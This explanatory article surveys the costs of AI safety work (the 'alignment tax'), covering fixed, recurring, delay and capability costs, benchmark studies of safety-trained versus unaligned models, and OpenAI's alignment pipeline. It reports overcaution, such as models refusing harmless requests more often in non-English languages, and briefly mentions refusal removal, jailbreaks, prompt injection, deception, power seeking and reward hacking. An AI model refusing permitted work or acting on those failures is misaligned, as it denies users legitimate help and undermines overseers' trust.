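# The Forms of Safety Cost in AI Development: One-Time Research, Running Overhead, Delay and Capability Limits

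## What safety costs a developer, and the four forms the cost takes

A safety cost is whatever a developer gives up to make an AI system safer, compared with building the same system without the safety measure. Researchers usually call it an alignment tax or a safety tax. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. Some of the cost is money spent on researchers' salaries, people who rate a model's answers, and computing time. The product may also answer a little worse, refuse harmless requests, reach customers later or lack a skill it could have had. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same customers, so a developer with high safety costs may lose sales to one with lower costs.

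### A difference between two systems

Measuring the cost takes two systems: the safer one and a baseline, meaning the less safe system that the developer could have had instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the comparison as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is a model that has only learned to predict text, and θ_safe is the same model after safety training. A positive difference is a tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on an online forum about AI risk, describes two extremes. If the difference is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. If safety eliminates all performance, the choice is between an unsafe system and no system.

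The measured cost of safety depends on the baseline. GPT-4, as OpenAI sold it, was far more useful than the raw text predictor underneath it, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* takes this as evidence that alignment has made leading models more capable. But post-training, which comes after a model has learned from raw text, teaches it both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and most customers are paying for the first. Compared with a model that follows instructions and refuses nothing, GPT-4 might well show a cost.

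A safety cost also has to be given for a specific level of safety, since a small improvement usually costs less than a large one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), an independent preprint, defines the burden of alignment as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. It treats this effort (training data, compute) separately from the capability the model loses in the process.

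Much of the technical literature uses "safety tax" to mean only the loss of capability. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which deals with models trained to reason at length before they answer, counts only the drop in reasoning performance from the original model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which is too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, reads the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that usefulness must fall. The narrow definition also leaves out most of what safety costs a developer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both the loss of capability and the difficulty of fitting a safety technique into an existing training process, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when both are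 low.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of the tax is older than the phrase, and it first took the form of a delay. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned advanced AI takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and its builders cannot always take the fastest route. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one hurrying but careful and the other cutting every corner. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less.

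Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave on 29 August 2019 in San Francisco at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He saw two ways of dealing with it, which the EA Forum's entry on the term explains. The first is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that they all pay. The second is to reduce the tax, by putting more work into algorithms that are easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

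Christiano's alignment tax covered less than safety cost does. According to a reader's summary beneath his post *AI alignment landscape*, the talk applied the tax only to alignment and treated the competence of AI systems and their effects on society separately. Safety cost also includes, for example, the cost of a filter that stops a criminal from misusing a model that is aligned with its user's wishes.

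### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the four forms

Whether a developer can bear a cost depends on how the cost grows with sales. Economists separate fixed cost, which a seller pays once whatever the volume sold, from marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The textbook *No Free Lunch* uses a roller coaster as its example: the theme park buys the ride once, and the more tickets it sells, the less of the purchase price each ticket has to cover. Selling more tickets does nothing of the kind for a marginal cost, because each new rider brings it again. In symbols, the cost of a unit is

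$$\frac{F}{Q} + m$$

where F is the one-time cost, Q the volume sold and m the cost of each unit. (The formula treats m as constant. In textbook examples it often rises at high volumes.)

For an AI developer, the unit is a request from a user. F covers research and training, and m is mostly inference, the computing needed to answer the request with the trained model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates both for OpenAI's GPT-5. In the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving roughly $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the model's release. These are outside estimates based on press reports and company statements, and the paper presents the four-month cut-off for research as illustrative. Some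 of that research will also have served later models. Still, the estimates suggest that inference is a very large expense and that a developer has only a short time to earn back its research spending.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better method of safety training costs a developer $10 million once, while a filter costs a tenth of a cent per request. The filter would cost $1 million for one billion requests, $10 million for ten billion and $100 million for a hundred billion. The filter would therefore be cheaper for a developer that handles fewer than ten billion requests, and the training method would be cheaper for one that handles more, even if both made the model equally safe.

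Safety can affect this calculation in four ways. A safety measure that raises F is a **fixed cost**, and one that raises m is a **recurring cost**. Slightly worse answers on every request are also a recurring cost, because customers get less for the same money, and so are false refusals, in which a system declines harmless requests. Costs that return with every new model count as recurring too, although they look fixed over the life of any one model. A developer that replaced its leading model as fast as OpenAI replaced GPT-5 would pay for a new round of safety tests about three times a year.

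The third form, a **delay cost**, pushes back the release date, which leaves less time to sell the model but doesn't change F or m. How much that matters depends on what ends the selling period. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the model behind GPT-5 within three months. If a rival's launch ends the selling period, each month of delay takes a month from an already short period. OpenAI's revenue was about $1.5 billion a month at that time, but a month's delay would have lost it less than that, because many customers would have kept paying for the older models.

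The fourth form is a **capability ceiling**, a useful skill or body of knowledge that a developer leaves out of a system, or out of its public version, for safety reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme case of a rule against building anything better than the AI systems of 2010. The rule would be safe because those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but it is hopeless as a proposal because so many developers would have strong reasons to break it. Real ceilings cost far less because they rule out one kind of request and leave the rest of the business in place.

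Delay and capability limits both reduce Q, the number of requests sold, so F is spread over fewer requests. A late release therefore raises the cost per request of every earlier investment, including those unrelated to safety.

The form the cost takes depends partly on the nature of the danger. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes problems that engineers solve once, after which applying the solution costs almost nothing, from problems that need new work as the technology advances. Error-correcting codes permanently solved the problem of noisy signals, for example, while computer security requires ongoing effort because each advance in the underlying systems creates new ways to attack them. Many problems have both elements, with a large one-time solution and smaller costs that continue indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his measure, total investment to date,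 does not separate research from the cost of applying it.

### How earlier schemes divide the cost

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divides alignment taxes into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the elapsed time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike thinks all three discourage adoption even where there is no competitor, because customers value a weaker model less, high expenses deter investment, and each day of waiting loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned version.

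How much each tax matters depends on the use. In a market for language models, Leike suspects that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He is much less concerned about performance taxes on AI systems that a laboratory uses for alignment research. If the computing for that research would cost 1% of what the next model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a laboratory could afford. For these systems, Leike expects development taxes to dominate, and delay would still matter because alignment research has to keep up with the models it is for.

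Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, draws a similar distinction between the ways an AI system can compete. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks at least about as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready sooner or not much later. Which of these matters depends on the kind of contest. If one AI system could improve itself so fast that its owner gained a decisive lead, a rival system twice as good at half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days later. If AI spread through the economy over decades, cost and performance would decide the outcome, and the date would hardly matter.

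Leike compares a model with an unaligned version of itself, while Kokotajlo compares it with whatever competitors have. If every developer adopted the same safety measure and were equally burdened by it, Leike's tax would remain but Kokotajlo's disadvantage would disappear.

| Form of safety cost | Effect on the developer | Leike's tax | Kokotajlo's competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | F rises | Development | Cost (building) |
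| Recurring cost | m rises, or every answer loses some value | Performance; development, where each new model needs the work again | Cost (operating); performance |
| Delay cost | Release moves back | Time-to-deployment | Date |
| Capability ceiling | Some requests are no longer for sale | Performance | Performance |

Kokotajlo's and Leike's categories don't match the four forms exactly. Kokotajlo's "cost" combines the costs of building and operating, which behave in opposite ways as sales grow. Leike's scheme has no obvious place for the computing that a safety filter uses on every request. His development taxes cover aligning the model, and he uses inference only to express lost quality as a cost.

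Both schemes put permanent capability limits and general losses of quality in the same category, performance. Leike's example of a performance tax is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety measures and found more users, though Leike warns that the products differed in other ways too. But a customer whose images all come out slightly worse may accept them or pay for a few more attempts, while a customer whose only use is blocked has to go elsewhere.

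### Conversions and mixtures

A developer can often trade one form of cost for another. Extra computing on each request can make up for lost quality, and Leike proposes measuring the loss by the computing needed to do so. One-time spending can shorten a delay, as when OpenAI reused data and code from earlier alignment work on later models. Research can also reduce a running cost. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* argues that the usual objection, that expensive safety measures cannot survive competition, assumes the developer pays for them on every action. If only one action in a thousand needs treatment at a hundred times the normal cost, the total bill rises by about 10%. The developer must first identify those actions, however, and any dangerous action it misses will not get the expensive treatment.

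A single safety measure can also impose several forms of cost at once. For example, a misuse classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The developer pays to design it, then pays for its computing on every request, and loses some goodwill whenever it blocks a harmless question. If the classifier isn't ready on time, it may delay the model's release. If it blocks an entire subject for every customer, it is also a capability limit. Each of the following sections covers one case, and several of the cases combine forms of cost in this way.

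## Comparing a safety-trained model with an unaligned twin

Safety training affects every answer a model gives, so any drop in quality is a recurring loss. To measure it, researchers need a twin of the model that never had the training. Developers rarely publish one, so researchers have used substitutes. Their results range from a small gain to the loss of half a model's reasoning score, partly because training methods differ and partly because the studies use different baselines.

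### Five possible baselines

The oldest baseline is the raw pretrained model. As with GPT-4, the comparison mixes the effects of safety training with those of learning to follow instructions. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) rejected this baseline in *Who Pays More for Safety?* because raw models often fail to hold a coherent conversation, which makes almost any assistant look good beside them. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 retrained to follow instructions, to a raw model of similar size. He thinks they would have done so even if OpenAI had spent far more computing on the raw model's answers. Comparison with a raw model therefore understates the cost of safety when measured by customer preference, but it can overstate the cost on academic tests because learning to follow instructions has side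 effects of its own.

The comparison that best fits the definition of a safety cost is with a "helpful-only" model, which gets the same post-training minus the safety part and is roughly the product the company could have sold. Laboratories that have such models keep them private, and Yoon and colleagues doubt that they are entirely free of safety training, since laboratories typically build them for adversarial testing. If a helpful-only model also received less polish than the public one, the measured cost would be too low.

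Outsiders can more easily get an open model whose refusals somebody has removed. It is well matched to the original because the two share nearly all their knowledge, but comparing them tends to underestimate the safety cost. Removing the refusals slightly damages the model, which makes the original look better by comparison. It also leaves the other effects of safety training in place, so if that training weakened the model's mathematics, both versions may be equally weak and the comparison will not show the loss.

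A developer can also compare a model with itself after switching off the external filters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, come close to such a pair. This comparison measures the cost of the filters well, but it always shows a cost of zero for safety training, because both versions have had it.

Customers mostly compare a product with a rival's. The gap between the two also reflects differences in data, size and price, so it can overstate or understate the cost of safety, as with DALL·E 2 and its less restricted competitors. It also leaves out any safety cost that both developers bear. This may still be the most useful of the five comparisons for predicting lost sales, since customers can't buy a twin that the developer never released.

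### Early results: losses, repairs and gains

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the problem in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) by using prompts instead of retraining the model. They placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. The baseline was the same model without the conversations.

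On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse when the conversations were included in the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. Changing the format of the Lambada questions moved the scores much more than the conversations did, so the loss is hard to distinguish from the effects of the test's format. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

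The model also had to process the conversations with every request, which used computing power and took up space that the user's own text could have filled. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training the model to respond as if the conversations were there, which replaced the running overhead with one-time training. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the one with the actual conversations about 53% of the time, so the trained version was only slightly worse.

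OpenAI's researchers found a clearer loss in InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people rank a model's answers, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers those people would rank highly. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on French-to-English translation, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models.

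To reduce the performance losses, the researchers mixed text from GPT-3's original training data into the human-feedback training, using eight times as many of these examples as training episodes. The losses shrank on every test, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. People liked its answers as much as before. Penalizing the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point was simpler but worked less well. Scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the model got much worse at producing answers people would prefer.

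The improvement for customers was much larger than the drop in benchmark scores. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Neither change is much evidence about safety in particular, however. Ouyang and colleagues allowed the model to produce harmful output if a user asked for it, and they describe its willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. The lower scores came mostly from training the model to follow instructions, so a developer with no interest in safety would have seen them too.

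Anthropic's next experiment did include harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the training improved results on almost all their language tests and was fully compatible with specialized skills such as programming and summarization. This is good evidence that post-training can make a model both safer and more capable, but it doesn't show how the model would have scored if Anthropic had trained it for helpfulness alone.

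### Pricing lost quality in computing

A three-point drop on a reading test is hard to weigh against a budget. Leike proposes measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs at inference to match the quality of the unaligned one. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is "best-of-n", in which the model writes n answers to the same request and the developer keeps the best.

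Suppose the model needs n answers on a share p of its tasks and one answer on the rest. Without the tax it would have written one answer for everything, so the extra computing is

$$T = p\,(n-1)$$

Always running best-of-2 gives 1 × (2 − 1), a tax of 100%, as Leike has it. His second example is best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, for which he gives 4 × 10% = 40%. That figure includes the first answer, which the developer would have paid for anyway. Counted in the same way as the first example, best-of-4 adds three answers on a tenth of the tasks, and the tax is 30%. (If the first answer did count, best-of-2 would be a 200% tax.)

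Even the corrected figure would be expensive for a popular product. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's inference spending for GPT-5 implies that a 30% tax would have cost about $1.2 billion over four months, more than half of the revenue left after paying for inference.

The conversion works for losses that another attempt can repair. A model that gets a sum right half the time will often get it right at least once in four attempts, but something must then pick out the correct answer, which also takes compute. A model that refuses a harmless question may well refuse it all four times, and more attempts won't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Leike's measure therefore works well for general loss of quality but poorly for refusals and capability ceilings.

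### Reasoning models

Models that write out a long chain of steps before answering have particular difficulty with safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this difficulty in *Safety Tax* using s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their baseline was the same model immediately before safety training, which is close to ideal.

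The researchers made two safer versions of the model by training each on 1,000 examples of harmful questions and refusals. In the first set, DirectRefusal, the reasoning was always the same sentence, saying roughly that the model should not answer. In the second, SafeChain, the model reasoned at length about the request before refusing. The researchers then tested each version on three sets of hard questions: the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest; GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions; and MATH500, another mathematics set. An automated checker also counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions received a harmful answer. All the figures below are percentages.

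| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much better at hard questions and much more likely to answer harmful ones. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at hard questions than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The safety training had almost no fixed cost, since it took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, but its recurring cost was very large because every later user would get the weaker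 model.

DirectRefusal probably did so much damage because its examples train the model to stop reasoning after one sentence, and nothing else in the training preserved longer reasoning about mathematics. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, without mixing in the ordinary data that had reversed most of InstructGPT's losses, so a careful developer would probably lose less capability.

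Results were less regular on two other reasoning models, LIMO and one built by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With DirectRefusal, both lost about 15 points on GPQA, while harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3% for DeepSeek's model and from 29.5% to 1.2% for LIMO. With SafeChain, DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points without becoming safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled its own output.

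Their safety score is also open to some doubt. One of the "harmful" questions they print asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and a refusal counts as a success, so some of the improvement in the last column must be false refusals. The AIME has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's loss of 10 points there amounts to three problems. Huang and colleagues had the model imitate example answers and say that their result may not carry over. DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones.

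Several later methods follow up on the suspicion about unfamiliar examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers the model towards refusing so that it writes its own safety examples and never has to imitate a larger model's style. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2025 approach that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. It also cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off. That is hard to reconcile with the results for DirectRefusal, which uses the shortest possible reasoning, unless the benefit reverses below some length. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally trains with verifiable rewards.

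So the loss that Huang and colleagues measured comes partly from their recipe, and research on better recipes is a one-time expense that could reduce the loss for everyone. It is less clear whether the loss can be eliminated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that earlier methods reduced the loss but a slight one remained. A developer would want an independent comparison before relying on the newer methods.

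### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

General benchmarks rarely include requests that a cautious model might refuse, which are the ones safety training affects most. To test such requests, Yoon and colleagues drew 100 prompts from each of three collections of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. One example is "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, making 1,800 test items including the English originals.

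Four open models answered them all: Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and Qwen3 (32 billion). So did a version of each with its refusals removed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful, seeing each pair twice in opposite orders, with instructions to ignore whether an answer complied with any safety policy. For each language L, Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost as the unaligned version's win rate:

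$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$$

The safety cost is the unaligned model's win rate, so 50% means that the two models are equally good. Anything below 50% means that the judge, on balance, preferred the safety-trained model, so a safety cost of 30% is not a loss of 30%. The table averages the win rates over the three collections, with Qwen3's extended reasoning switched off. Its last column gives the typical length of the unaligned version's English answers as a multiple of the safety-trained version's.

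| Model | Win rate in English | Win rate in the other five languages | Gap (points) | Relative length in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | 1.26 |

In tests by Yoon and colleagues, people who write in other languages bear a much higher cost than English speakers with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but the gap is absent for Llama 3.3 and reversed for Qwen3. Their main finding, that the cost is "consistently" higher in other languages, is therefore too strong. They attribute Qwen3's reversal to its safety training failing to take effect outside English, but their own count of unsafe answers only weakly supports this. On prompts designed to elicit harmful material, Qwen3 answered unsafely 6.7% of the time in English and between 3.5% and 10.2%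 of the time in the other languages.

They also describe a "double penalty", in which speakers of a language get both weaker protection and less helpful answers. The weaker protection is clearest in Llama 3.3, which gave unsafe answers to 16% of those prompts in Vietnamese and 8% in English. Gemma 3's safety improvement in other languages was within about two points of its improvement in English, and the main disadvantage for speakers of those languages was the loss of helpfulness.

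#### What remains when nobody is refused

False refusals account for much of the safety cost on the hardest prompts. On the collection closest to the safety boundary, Gemma 3 refused 22% of the harmless requests in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while the unaligned version refused none. Refusals were much rarer on the other two collections, but the gap between languages persisted. On one of them, Gemma 3 refused 1 in 100 English prompts and 8 in 100 Arabic prompts, while the unaligned version's win rate rose from 7.5% in English to 24.3% in Arabic. The seven extra refusals per 100 prompts can explain at most 7 of those roughly 17 points.

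Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons for its preference in pairs where both versions had answered. The most common reason was that one answer was more informative, with more usable steps or wider coverage. For example, when asked for the steps to test security cameras, both versions of Qwen2.5 gave accurate lists, but the unaligned version also suggested testing the cameras' movement and their links to alarms, and keeping a record of the results. The judge rated it slightly better. A customer would probably never notice such a loss, and a count of refusals would not include it. The classification covers preferences for either version, so it describes how the answers differ but not how much safety training worsened them.

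#### How far to trust the win rate

The judge may favor longer answers because its instructions include checking for missing useful information, and longer answers leave out less. In English, the four models' win rates rise in the same order as the relative length of the unaligned answers. This pattern is consistent with a length bias, but four models are too few to prove one. Removing Gemma 3's refusals made its English answers about 30% shorter but barely changed their length in other languages, so a length bias would make the loss from safety training look unusually small in English. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, about two-thirds of the total, most of the gap remained. Gemma 3's fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0.

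One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked the AI judge by rating roughly 100 pairs, and chose the same verdict about 77% of the time. Where both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed in 88% to 93% of cases. No one ran this check for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. A second AI judge, GPT-5.2, produced nearly the same win rates, though both judges come from the same company and may share biases.

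The other weakness is that removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable. On a general multilingual test, removing them lowered Llama 3.3's average score by 0.4 points and Gemma 3's by 3.8. This damage inflates the safety-trained model's win rate, so the unaligned Gemma 3's 17.5% win rate in English is poor evidence that safety training made Gemma 3 more helpful. Damage doesn't fully explain the result, however, because Qwen3's score fell almost as much as Gemma 3's and its unaligned version still won 57% of the time in English.

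The gap between languages is more reliable than any single win rate, because damage that is equal in every language cancels out. Yoon and colleagues tested the gap by repeating the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Qwen2.5's gap vanished, as expected if safety training had caused it. Gemma 3's fell to 6.2 points, so about a third of its original gap seems to come from something else, perhaps the removal of the refusals.

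Finally, the study built a real twin by training two copies of a small Qwen3 base model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same 60,000 multilingual examples of following instructions. One copy then got 20,000 more examples of that kind, making it in effect a helpful-only model, while the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The helpful-only copy's win rate in English was 57.9%, almost the same as that of the larger Qwen3 with its refusals removed. This is probably the study's best single estimate of the loss from safety training on such requests, which is modest but real.

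Even this pair is not perfectly matched. The safer copy was also trained on 20,000 fewer ordinary examples, which may account for some of its loss. A developer with a fixed training budget would face the same trade-off. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, however, the helpful-only copy won only about 42% of the time. If English safety training had no effect in those languages, the figure should have been close to 50%, so a failure of that training to carry over can't explain why the judge preferred the safety-trained copy. Yoon and colleagues left out Korean because the small models wrote it badly.

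## One-time research: OpenAI's instruction-following pipeline

OpenAI also published figures on what InstructGPT cost to develop before any customer saw it. The company built a pipeline for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions and reused much of it on later models, as one would expect of a one-time cost. Most of the cost, like the lower benchmark scores, came from teaching the model to follow instructions, so the total is closer to an upper limit on the cost of safety than to an estimate of it.

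### What each new model needs again

GPT-3's customers rarely sent plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues began by having contractors write some. They trained an early model on these, let customers try it on a web page, and collected the customers' requests as prompts for the next version. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on 31,000 prompts by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's predictions as the reward. Finally, contractors compared the finished model's answers with those of other models.

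| Step | What carries over | What a new model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The existing collection | Additions as customers' uses change |
| Demonstrations | The written answers | Little, unless standards change |
| Imitation training | Code | A new training run |
| Comparisons | Some of the old rankings | Rankings of the new model's own answers |
| Reward model | Code | Retraining on the new rankings |
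| Reinforcement learning | Code and prompts | A new training run |
| Human evaluation | Instructions and experienced contractors | Fresh judgments |

The split between the last two columns is inferred from how the method works, since OpenAI has not published one. Ouyang and colleagues do say the ranking and reinforcement-learning stages can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons gathered on the best model so far.

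### The bill, and what reuse does to it

The pipeline used little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measure it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second. Imitation training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final reinforcement-learning model took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI put the whole procedure at less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining.

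In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike makes a "pretty rough" guess that InstructGPT's total development cost was about 5–20% of GPT-3's. His estimate includes code, hiring and managing contractors, researchers' time, and computing. It measures something different from the figure for the final training runs alone, but the gap between the two suggests that OpenAI spent far more on people and experiments than on those runs.

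Leike thinks most of this cost does not depend on model size. If so, the same effort on a model that cost ten times as much to develop as GPT-3 would come to only 0.5–2% of the total. He expects the share to fall less than that, because a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

His figures for time show how far reuse can go. The pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI could later produce "a pretty good model" within three, using existing data and code. For N models in a row, the average time per model is

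$$\frac{9 + 3(N-1)}{N} = 3 + \frac{6}{N}$$

months, which is six months for two models and four for six. In effect, OpenAI paid six of the first nine months once and pays the other three again with every model. If spending fell in the same proportion as time, which Leike doesn't claim, a pipeline that cost 10% of GPT-3's budget the first time would cost a little over 3% of it on each later model.

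### A fixed amount per generation, or one discovery

Leike's example of a 1,000% tax on AI systems that do alignment research belongs to the first of two scenarios, in which each new generation of models needs a fixed amount of research. If the research would cost a share w of the new model's development cost, and the safety measures on the AI researcher add a tax T, the bill is

$$w(1 + T)$$

With w at 1% and T at 10 (1,000%), the formula gives Leike's figure of 11%. He writes that a tax of 10 times or even 100 times could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. At 100 times, though, the formula gives 101%, so the research would cost slightly more than the model. A tax that high is affordable here only if the untaxed work is far below 1% of the budget. Leike adds that the tax must not rise much from one generation to the next, or the taxes compound.

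In the other scenario, researchers need one solution that keeps working however capable models become. The outcome then depends on whether the total cost of finding it, X, is less than Y, the most humanity could raise before it is too late. Unless the cost without the tax is already close to Y, a high tax wastes money but doesn't change the outcome.

Only the second scenario describes a fixed cost, because the solution would work for every later model and, if its discoverers published it, for every developer. The cost in the first scenario recurs. Leike warns against counting the search for a permanent solution as a cost of today's products, which don't need one.

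### Methods that expire

Leike himself calls the saving from nine months to three misleading as a forecast, because at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques. Training on human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he said that it "won't scale" to systems doing the work of millions of people, since nobody could check that much work in detail. If a method costs F to develop, serves L generations of models and needs an amount r of fresh work for each, the cost per generation is

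$$\frac{F}{L} + r$$

A method that lasts for one generation is a recurring cost, whatever the accounts call it.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that parts of the work have to be redone. In the safety-tax experiments on s1.1-32B, reasoning training undid much of the caution that the model had learned earlier, so the researchers had to train it again. Tests also become outdated. After cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It added tests, including a hacking exercise that no permitted action could solve. Anthropic found no single cause for the decline in biased reasoning across its successive models, but it suspects that newer training environments explain it. This is a company's account of its own products, and it describes replacing tests and training material more than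 replacing a method.

Some methods fail to carry over even between models of the same period. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. On a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as with correct answers, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days and a total of 800 hours of work. Their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic had tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence against automated research in general. But it shows that a method that works on small models may not save a developer any work on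 the model it sells.

### The automated researchers

If methods keep going out of date, the cost of developing new ones matters more. AI agents have begun to do some of that work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an agent could reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a larger scale and compared them with people. Its original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a broader claim.

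The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a harmful answer
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

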